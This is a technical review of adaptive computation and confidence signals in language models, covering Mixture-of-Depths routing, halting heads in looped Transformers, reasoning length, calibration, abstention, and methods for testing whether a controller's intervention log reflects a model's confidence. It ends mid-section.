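Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) fixed the amount of computation in advance in *Mixture-of-Depths* and trained the model to select where to use it. In their Transformers, some layers have a router that gives every token a score. The k tokens with the highest scores go through the layer, and the others skip it unchanged. The best version had routers at every other layer, with k set to 256 of 2,048 tokens (12.5%).

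The designers choose k before training, so the layer processes the same share of tokens in a nursery rhyme as in a mathematical proof, and that share contains no information about either text. The router's selection of tokens can still be informative, but only relative to the rest of the text. For example, a moderately difficult token might go through the layer in an easy text and skip it in a hard one.

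When Raposo and colleagues replaced the router with random choice, the models became much worse, so the router's choices must contain information about where computation helps. They also report, from a preliminary analysis, that tokens that went through more layers tended to have more spread-out output probabilities, which they say may correspond to harder predictions.

If a token skips a layer, later tokens can't attend to it at that layer. The router may therefore select a token because later text depends on it, even if the prediction at that point is easy. A character's name in the first sentence of a story could be such a token. Selection by this router is evidence that processing the token helps the model somewhere in the text, but not necessarily that the token was difficult for the model.

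### Three ways to count rounds

A halting head in a looped Transformer works as follows:

1. The shared block of layers runs once and produces the activations hₜ for round t.
2. The head computes λₜ = σ(w · hₜ), the probability of stopping now if the token has not stopped already. Training sets w.
3. The probability of stopping at exactly round t is pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁). The last permitted round receives whatever probability remains.
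4. An exit rule adds up p₁ + p₂ + … and stops the token at the first round where the total reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

Suppose the model can run up to four rounds.

| Round | λₜ | pₜ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 30% | 9% | 79% |
| 4 | – | 21% | 100% |

The average number of rounds is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.21, or about 2. With a 90% threshold, the token runs all four rounds, because the probabilities total only 79% after the third. With a 60% threshold, the same head output stops the token after two rounds.

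In October 2026, Wu, Heo and Tan, three researchers at Apple, measured how large these differences are in language models they trained to run up to eight rounds per token (*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*). The next table compares two of these models, each with 370 million parameters. The last column is for batches of texts, which servers process together. Each pass continues until the slowest token in the batch has stopped.

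| How training scored the rounds | Threshold | Average implied by the head | Rounds a token runs | Rounds for a batch of 32 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one weighted mixture | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Each round separately | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |

The first model needs slightly fewer rounds than the second by the head's average, but almost three times as many by the number of rounds its tokens run. An analyst could therefore conclude that the text is easier for either model, depending on which column they use.

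Wu and colleagues found that in Ouro, a publicly released looped model, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of the rounds at a threshold that preserved quality, but a pass over a batch of 32 tokens skipped only about 1%. The batch figure is the right one for measuring saved computation because, as Le and colleagues point out, using an earlier prediction saves none if the later rounds run anyway. But it is the worst figure for inferring a state, because it depends on the slowest of the 32 tokens.

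The first model's head gives a low average because of how training used its probabilities. During training, the model predicted from an average of the activations from all eight rounds, weighted by those probabilities, and never from a single round's alone. When the researchers gave the final module only the last round's activations, the model's error rose by 0.175 bits per byte of text. For comparison, the gap between their smallest model (140 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion) is 0.24. Because the probabilities served as weights, an average of 3.74 rounds did not mean that a token could safely stop after about four.

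Scoring each round separately corrects this, but training in these experiments also needed a strong penalty that pulls the head's probabilities towards a fixed pattern with an average of about three rounds. When the penalty's weight was 0.01, tokens went through more than six of the eight rounds, even with a threshold of 5%. They went through about three when the weight was 0.1 and the threshold was 30%. The average depth therefore reflects the developers' choice of penalty and threshold much more than how difficult the text was for the model.

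The way the head distributes rounds among tokens is more informative. Wu and colleagues tested this in a 140-million-parameter model with something like a matched random control. They kept the numbers of rounds that the exit rule had chosen but assigned them to tokens at random. Error rose by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's lead over a comparison model that ran every token for the same number of rounds. The head's choices therefore carried some information about which tokens benefit from more computation.

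### How a halting head changes the model

Training a halting head together with a model also changes the model. In the usual method, which Ouro's developers used for part of its training, the head's stopping probability for each round also sets how much that round's prediction error counts:

training loss = Σ pₜ × (error at round t) + penalty

If the head gives round 2 a low probability, errors at round 2 add little to the loss, so training does little to improve the predictions there. The head therefore helps to shape the activations that it later takes as input.

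Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these two roles by training some models with a head and others without one. For the models without a head, they used fixed weights for the rounds, the same for every input, and added a simple stopping rule after training, such as stopping once the gap between the two highest output scores passes a threshold.

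The main task was arithmetic with up to ten operations on whole numbers modulo 23, which wrap round to 0 after 22. The models could run up to six rounds. The next table gives the average number of rounds, over three training runs, that each version needed to reach a given accuracy. All the versions used fixed weights or a penalty that favoured early rounds.

| Training | What decides when to stop | 95% accuracy | 98% | 99% |
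|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The same round for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weights | Gap between the two highest scores | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| With a simple head | The head | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| With a two-layer head | The head | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

Those models' predictions stayed uncertain for more rounds on expressions with more operations, even though the fixed-weight training didn't teach them to stop early on easy problems. A simple stopping rule could be based on that uncertainty. The same happened on a second artificial task. A model's confidence can therefore vary with difficulty even without a halting head.

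The heads did respond to difficulty, giving harder expressions a higher probability of stopping late. The models trained jointly with them did worse because the answers available at each round were worse. Popescu and colleagues confirmed this by freezing trained models and fitting new heads to them. A new head on a frozen fixed-weight model reached nearly full accuracy in few rounds, while a new head on a frozen jointly trained model did no better than the original head. The heads could therefore learn a good stopping rule, and the main problem was the effect of joint training on the model's computation.

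An early stop can be misleading about whether a model's answer is right. Among the models tested for speed, the fixed-weight model stopped after 1.26 rounds on average and answered every problem correctly. The model with a trained head stopped after 1.59 rounds and was right 75.4% of the time. Running it for all six rounds would have raised its accuracy only to 76.1%. Stopping early was therefore sensible for both models, although about a quarter of the second model's answers were wrong.

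Popescu and colleagues then compared Ouro's trained head with simple stopping rules, using two sizes of the model and six standard benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate than the head in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer rounds in seven, and did both in three. Many of the differences are small and come from single runs, so neither approach is clearly better.

The Ouro figures are also hard to compare across tasks, because the researchers chose a separate stopping threshold for each benchmark. The smaller model's head stopped after 2.72 rounds on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and after 2.65 on the harder ARC-Challenge, where accuracy was 23 points lower. The larger model's head also stopped earlier on ARC-Challenge, after 3.38 rounds compared with 3.68 on ARC-Easy. The thresholds alone may explain these differences, so the earlier stops don't show that the models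 were more confident on the harder questions or had given up on them.

### Reasoning length when the model sets its own effort

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and then outputs a marker that ends the reasoning. At each token, the model can either continue or stop. Many researchers treat the number of reasoning tokens as a measure of the model's effort.

Reasoning length depends on the effort setting and the model as well as the problem. Most providers let the user choose an effort level. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising this setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lengthens the average answer on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. The settings also differ between companies, and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns that the computation they trigger is not fully comparable. In tests of models that answer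 questions about images, *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that moving up one model size often shortened the output by about as much as moving to an easier group of questions. Comparisons of length are therefore safest within one model at one setting.

Even then, length may have little to do with difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly as the number of steps taken by A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising squares first. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid with one algorithm and solved each with A*. They then trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out the A* steps followed by the path.

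On 1,000 new mazes from the same algorithm, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its reasoning tended to be longer where the A* search was longer. It solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On mazes from other algorithms, the link between reasoning length and difficulty weakened as the mazes became less like those in training, and for one type it disappeared.

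Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it requires. This is well supported for their model, since an empty grid is easy for A* but unlike anything the model had learned to imitate. They also extend the conclusion to large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which is a much bigger step. Their model learned by copying search records of a given length, whereas developers train large reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which could favour longer reasoning where it helps. The result does show that a good correlation between reasoning length and required computation on familiar problems can fail on unfamiliar ones.

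### Comparisons with human response times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues found that large reasoning models reason at greater length on problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise the published results for DeepSeek-R1 on seven kinds of task. The correlation between reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven task averages.

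The second figure rests on only seven data points, and tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, including how much there is to read. Arthur (2026) corrected for the length of each problem in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. 120 people and several models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. Across 160 stories, the corrected correlation between reasoning length and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models, so reasoning length accounted for 5% to 30% of the remaining variation in response times.

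DeepSeek-V3, which has no special reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. The experiment could not reliably distinguish this from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Some of the correlation may therefore come from ordinary text generation, since a puzzling story leaves more to explain.

Reasoning length tracked problem difficulty more closely when it was averaged over many runs. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 for a single run that always took the most probable token to 0.55 for the average of 25 randomly sampled runs. Claims about a single run therefore warrant caution, because its length includes a good deal of variation unrelated to the problem.

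Hu and Wang review several objections to the comparison. Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that changing GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long reasoning for questions as simple as 2 + 2. Dujmović (2026) argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, as a bird and a car can. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a regularity worth explaining, whatever mechanism produces it. Their reply defends a claim about which problems take longer, but it does not support the stronger claim that models and people reason by the same process.

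Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The correlations with human times were nearly identical at all three levels, and they conclude that the link comes from training and holds across effort settings. However, the setting barely changed reasoning length on most tasks. By their own standard, stable correlations are uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length, so the test is weak. They suggest that effort acts as an upper limit, which might be true of these models, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's output more than doubled when its setting changed.

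Their arithmetic results are better evidence. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the version of a problem that people find harder, such as one with three numbers to add instead of two, also led to longer reasoning. A fixed habit of writing a lot would not produce this pattern, though part of the difference in length may arise because adding three numbers takes more writing than adding two.

Hu and Wang also describe earlier work in which developers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's output. The smaller models still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation between its length and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. This supports a narrow reading of the maze experiment, whose model also learned by imitation. Anyone using reasoning length as evidence should therefore find out how the developers trained the model.

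### Long reasoning on the same problem

We can't infer from a correlation across problems what a long run means on a single problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the models again reasoned longer on problems that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

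People seem to give up early on some puzzles and solve others by persisting, while the models more often kept writing without reaching the answer. On H-ARC, the models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of similar length. A long time spent on a puzzle is weak evidence that a person will solve it, but unusually long reasoning from one of these models suggests that it will fail.

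A set of intuitive reasoning questions gave similar results, but on a third task, about relations between items, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so the estimate is imprecise. The data also contain only one attempt per model on each problem, so the comparison is between different models on the same problem and does not establish that any single model writes more when it is about to fail.

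Wang explains the difference as a tradeoff between the expected gain from another step and the resources it uses. Two systems can stop at different times on a problem that is equally hard for both, because they differ in the expected improvement from another step, the value assigned to a right answer or the resources each step uses. A model whose training rewarded some feature of long answers might also keep reasoning after its accuracy has stopped improving.

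Some reasoning comes after the model has written its answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classified 277,534 steps in models' mathematical reasoning and found that double-checks made after that point rarely led to a substantive change. Counting them towards the answer would exaggerate how much work it took. The model may also have settled on an answer before writing it, which probes of its activations can test.

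Wang proposes assigning token limits at random to find out what additional reasoning achieves. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times with different limits, and ask for a final answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ends or reaches its limit. If accuracy rises with the limit, long reasoning is useful on average, even though some long runs fail. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the extra length is not a sign of productive effort.

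### Is a choice made inside the model better evidence?

A controller inside the model usually has better inputs than one outside it. A router that receives only the prompt cannot distinguish between runs on the same prompt, whereas a halting head reads activations that change from token to token and round to round. The shuffling test by Wu and colleagues confirms that the head's choices depend on some of that information.

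But a program outside the model can read the same activations, or the scores computed from them. In the experiments by Popescu and colleagues, simple stopping rules based on these did better than trained heads on arithmetic and about as well on Ouro. Their stops are also easier to interpret than a trained head's. If a rule stops the model when the gap between its two highest scores passes a threshold, any stop before the final round is direct evidence of a large gap, which is one measure of confidence. A trained head could stop because the answer is ready, because further rounds would not help or because the training penalty was high.

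Training a controller together with the model may also make the controller's output a poor measure of the quantity it seems to represent, because the model can adapt to the controller. Graves's networks, for example, inflated their late activations, which got around the time penalty. An outside program that only reads activations leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't cause this adaptation.

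Where a reasoning model's text ends depends on more information than a halting head uses, because the whole network helps choose each token. The ending also has more possible causes, including the effort setting, rewards for length, imitation and the model's writing habits. It can come before or after the model reaches an answer, just as MetaCtrl's "stop think" ended one run before the answer had appeared and another after. For one model at one setting, on familiar kinds of problem, average length over many runs is reasonable evidence of which problems are harder for that model, but the length of a single run is weak evidence of the model's confidence in that run.

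The controller's inputs and training objective therefore matter more than whether it sits inside the model. If the engineer wants to know whether model B is unsure at the end of a paragraph, a simple outside program that records B's output probabilities there would give better evidence than a halting head trained inside B to save computation.

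## Checking the claim against the model's behaviour

The engineer can check what the log suggests against what model B does when nothing interrupts it. The right measure depends on the claim.

### Which measure fits which claim

To test a claim about competence, the engineer switches the controller off, runs A and B many times on each problem with the same settings, and counts the correct answers.

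To check a claim about confidence, the engineer can use the three measures that Keeling and Street describe, or let the model decline to answer or pass the question on, but each of these methods has a weakness.

| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Many providers don't release them |
| Agreement between samples | Describes the prompt and not any single run |
| Stated confidence | Often high whether or not the answer is right |
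| Willingness to abstain | Depends on the model's threshold as well as its confidence |

Abstention can be an especially misleading sign of confidence, because a model that never abstains may still be quite unsure. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. The best strategy is to answer only if confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. Even with much larger penalties, the models answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models would have scored better if a program had applied this rule to their stated confidence.

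In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. The correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had earlier answered correctly was never above 0.3 after correcting for surface features such as length and topic. Some models rarely passed a question on, even when the teammate had a perfect record.

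Measures of confidence also vary with the difficulty of the problem. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics problems in seven ways and recorded how often a model's answers disagreed. Disagreement correlated with the share of other models that failed the problem, at 0.53 to 0.56 overall and 0.42 to 0.55 even among problems that the model had answered correctly. A controller that responds only to the difficulty of the prompt could therefore appear to track B's confidence.

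### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure is *calibrated* if its percentages match how often the model is right. It *discriminates* if it gives right answers higher values than wrong ones.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. The first gives 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5. The second gives 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one, so its AUC is 1, but it is badly calibrated. *Expected calibration error*, a common summary of calibration, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. It is 0 for the first model and about 39 percentage points for the second.

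Real models can resemble the second one. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal multiple-choice questions, some of which had no correct option. When no option was correct, it chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its stated confidence was still useful, because discarding answers below 90% removed many of the wrong choices.

A model that can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones in one setting may not be able to in another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports that three Gemma 3 models passed a validity check when they had to keep or withdraw each answer. On a different test, their stated confidence had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance.

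A log of yes-or-no interventions contains no percentages to calibrate, but the engineer can test whether it discriminates.

### Running one prompt many times

The most informative test removes differences between prompts. The engineer picks a problem that B sometimes solves and runs it several hundred times with random sampling. In each run, the program records whether it would interrupt, but lets the run finish. The engineer then compares the runs that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones.

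If the program would have interrupted 20% of the right runs and 35% of the wrong ones, the log tracks something that varies with success. That may be B's confidence, or it may be arithmetic slips that the program detected while B remained fully confident.

If the rate is 27% in both groups, the simplest explanation is that the log reflects only the prompt. The program could also be responding to a feature of the text unrelated to success, or to B's confidence if that doesn't predict B's errors on this problem. To check the last possibility, the engineer can sort the runs by the probability B assigned to its answer and compare the interruption rates again.

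*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why pooling different prompts can mislead. In its example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the first question, where every answer has a certainty score of 1, and one right on the second, where every answer has a score of 0. The AUC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question.

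They also measured this in five reasoning models. A certainty score based on output probabilities averaged an AUC of 0.615 for separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and the equivalent figure for ranking questions by how often the model answered them correctly was 0.740. For GPT-OSS-20B, the two figures were 0.529 and 0.668, so its output probabilities contained some information about which questions it would get right but hardly any about which attempts had succeeded. If even a model's own output probabilities do this poorly, an outside controller may easily fail the test.

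### How many runs the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 35% at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about 138 right runs and 138 wrong ones. Detecting a difference between 25% and 30% would take about 1,250 of each. If B solves the problem 90% of the time, wrong runs are scarce, so detecting even the larger difference takes roughly 800 runs in total. Problems that B solves about half the time therefore require the fewest runs.

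These figures assume independent observations, so each run should count once, because ten decisions within a run are not independent. If their correlation is 0.3, then 1,000 decisions contain about as much information as 270 independent ones. Ignoring this dependence makes results look more precise than they are, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for *clustered standard errors*, which correct for it.

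A result from one problem may not apply to others. The engineer can spread the runs over ten or twenty problems, as long as each comparison is between runs on the same problem and only the differences are averaged.

### Recording the choice before the outcome

Runs that end in a wrong answer tend to be longer, which gives a controller more chances to intervene. On the mathematics problems in *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models gave wrong answers that were on average over 5,500 tokens longer than their right answers to the same problems. According to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), most of the extra text comes after the reasoning has gone wrong.

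Suppose a program interrupts at random, with a 5% chance at the end of each paragraph. It will interrupt at least once in 64% of runs with 20 paragraphs and in 87% of runs with 40. If the longer runs are wrong more often, the program will seem to detect errors.

The engineer should therefore compare the same stretch of each run, such as the first ten paragraphs, and choose the cut-off before grading any answers. The stretch should also end before B writes its answer. Otherwise the program may be responding to the finished answer, and its choice would not be evidence about B's state while B was still working.

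An early cut-off can miss differences that appear later in a response. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty near the start was almost useless for separating right from wrong attempts at the same question, while certainty near the end was more informative. The engineer should therefore test several positions and report all of them, even if the rates are equal over the first few paragraphs.

### Interventions that cause the errors

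The program must not actually interrupt runs in this test, because an interruption can change the outcome. Suppose it interrupts 27% of runs at random, and each interruption lowers B's chance of a right answer from 58% to 40%. The log will then show interruptions in 20% of the right runs and 35% of the wrong ones, the same pattern that seemed to show detection. Conversely, if interruptions repair many errors, a program that detects errors well may show equal interruption rates in right and wrong runs.

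Harm on this scale is realistic. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an AI agent would fail, with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most 4 points.

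Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the same tasks with and without interventions. If p is the agent's failure rate on its own, r the share of failures that interventions repair and d the share of successes that they disrupt, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time on its own. Interventions repaired about 12% of its failures and disrupted about 56% of its successes. They still raised its success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, because there were so few successes to disrupt.

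When the program can't run silently, randomising its decisions is the alternative.

### What the log adds to output probabilities

If the log passes the same-prompt test, the engineer next checks whether it contains information that B's output probabilities don't. To do this, they fit a model that uses the probability B gave its answer to predict whether a run will succeed, then add the log as an input and see whether predictions for new runs improve. The log would add information if, for example, among runs in which B gave its answer a probability of 80% to 90%, B was right in 85% of those without a recorded interruption and 70% of those with one.

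If the log adds no information to B's output probabilities, it may still track B's confidence, because a program that detected B's output confidence perfectly would also add nothing. The log would then be accurate but unnecessary. If the log does add information, that information may be about errors B hasn't detected. The log would then be evidence of B's chance of success, not its confidence.

The answer also depends on what the engineer tries to predict, because a signal that adds almost nothing about whether an answer is correct can add a lot about what the model will do next. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used output probabilities and stated confidence together to predict both outcomes in four models. Output probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in whether an answer was right, and stated confidence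 typically added about 2%. The stronger of two measures of stated confidence typically accounted for 34% of the explained variation on its own when the outcome was whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

When a model decides whether to answer, it acts as its own controller. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether its confidence affects that decision. The experiment had four phases:

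1. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer, after rescaling the probabilities to improve their calibration. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them.
3. The researchers steered a different model, Gemma 3 27B, towards higher or lower confidence while it answered 500 questions with the option to abstain.
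4. GPT-4o received an explicit threshold, such as 70%, and an instruction to abstain if its confidence was lower.

The model's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

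The researchers derived the steering vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on 25 of them and weakly preferred it on the other 25. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

The researchers estimate that 67% of this effect came from a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is less informative than it seems because the analysis partly restates the result. Gemma abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, and the measured shift includes that same probability. The steering vector may also represent a general readiness to answer rather than confidence in a particular answer.

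The first two phases are better evidence about confidence, because the researchers measured it before GPT-4o could abstain. But the model answered each question only once per phase, so the result doesn't establish that abstention follows changes in confidence between runs of the same prompt.

In the fourth phase, higher thresholds led to more abstention, which seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues. This may be because Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Abstention rates also ranged from 27% to 82% across models in the second phase, so comparing them between models has the same problem as comparing intervention rates.

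### A controller that receives stated confidence

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a controller that uses a model's statements about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first estimates how likely it is to know how to solve a problem. After each attempt, it states how confident it is in the answer. A small classifier, trained on 100 other problems, uses the two numbers to decide whether to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. If there are several attempts, a separate step chooses between them without access to the confidence figures.

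On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with 2.4 attempts per problem on average. Without the controller, the nine models tested did not consistently reason longer when their stated confidence was low.

A retry in this system's log is evidence that the model stated low confidence, because stated confidence is the controller's only input. It is also evidence that the attempt may have failed. When stated confidence after the first attempt was low, 16% of answers were right, compared with 67% when it was high. Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models to pass all the checks for calibration and discrimination, so a retry in another model's log could be much weaker evidence of failure. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence after an attempt had an AUC of 0.74 but a calibration error of 53 points.

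Stated confidence in the log also varied more across problems (standard deviation 0.270) than across attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). In a test on 100 problems, choosing the most confident of four attempts gave 44% accuracy, the same as a single attempt, so the small differences in confidence between attempts did not improve selection in this test.

The same 100 problems provide only weak evidence that the controller picks the right moments to retry. The controller scored 47.0% (95% interval: 37% to 57%), while random retries with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%.

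### Responding to doubt without producing it

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) separated a model's ability to signal doubt from its response to signs of doubt. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters worked through mathematics problems and wrote two percentages after each step, one for their confidence in that step and one for everything so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in each faulty solution. This gave 2,017 solutions with errors.

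The models' confidence in the solution so far seldom fell much when they made their first error. It dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of first errors for Llama and fewer than 2% for the other models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated faulty from sound steps with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.56. A step's position was a better predictor, with an AUC of about 0.7, because later steps are more likely to follow an error.

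Theron then cut solutions off just after the first error, replaced both percentages with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same after sound steps in correct solutions. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Stated confidence in the faulty step | After an error: 95% inserted | 10% inserted | After a sound step: 95% inserted | 10% inserted |
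|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Inserting a confidence of 10% made all four models more likely to recover from an error, but also more likely to abandon sound reasoning. When the prompt told Llama to re-examine its work if confidence was below 50%, inserting 10% after a sound step lowered its success rate by 22.8 points.

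A model's response to a signal does not show that the model produces that signal itself. Phi-4 reacted strongly to a low percentage but almost never wrote one when it made a mistake. Likewise, if interruptions that express doubt improve B's answers, B can use doubt that someone else supplies, but it may not have been in doubt beforehand. The same applies to steering Gemma towards low confidence, so the unsteered phases matter for the claim that models use their own confidence.

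The four models are small and have no special reasoning training. They may also register errors internally without expressing them as percentages. Other ways of asking give better results. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUC of 0.74 across four models and nine benchmarks, even with question difficulty held constant.

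### Where a log can add something

Behaviour is weaker evidence when the usual measures barely vary. Ackerman found that models that reason before answering tend to give their final answer a probability close to 100%. That probability doesn't show whether a run went straight to the answer or changed course five times. A controller that read the reasoning as it developed may have recorded the difference.

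Some tasks happen only once. After an AI agent has changed a customer's booking, an engineer can't repeat the task 100 times under the same conditions to measure agreement or accuracy. The log may be the only record of what happened before the change.

A log can also help to locate a state in time, because interventions occur at particular paragraphs, while a right or wrong answer is one result for a whole run. The engineer can restart the model from the points of intervention, and from others chosen at random, to find where its answers begin to diverge.

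In each case, the engineer should first run the same-prompt test on similar tasks that can be repeated. A high overall score for the controller does not replace this test. Vasudev and colleagues calculated their AUC of 0.94 from 1,372 samples from only 21 tasks, so their predictor may mainly have learned to recognise tasks on which agents usually fail.

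## Checking the claim against the model's internal activity

Two different processes can produce the same answers with the same frequency, so behavioural tests may not settle a claim about cognition. An engineer who can run the model on their own machines can also examine its activations. They can train a probe to read a property from the activations, or change them and observe what the model does next.

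A probe adds independent readings to a log. For example, a probe for whether B has settled on an answer gives a reading at the end of every paragraph, even where the program didn't interrupt. The engineer can use these readings to estimate the program's hit rate and false alarm rate. The engineer can also change the activations the probe reads to test whether they affect B's answers. If the answers stay the same, B may not be using that information.

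### Control tasks

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so a high score may mean only that the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. The activations can't encode the random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

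selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared, because linear probes were more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second.

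Assigning random labels to words does not provide a suitable control for every probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task is quite unlike a real language task, because the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. In reasoning models, the easiest way for a probe to predict the labels is often from the position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore compares its probes with others trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The engineer could shuffle labels among runs of the same problem at the same paragraph. If a probe does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it has learned only to recognise the problem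 and the paragraph.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The model may still not use this information, because what earlier layers compute may have no effect on later ones.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

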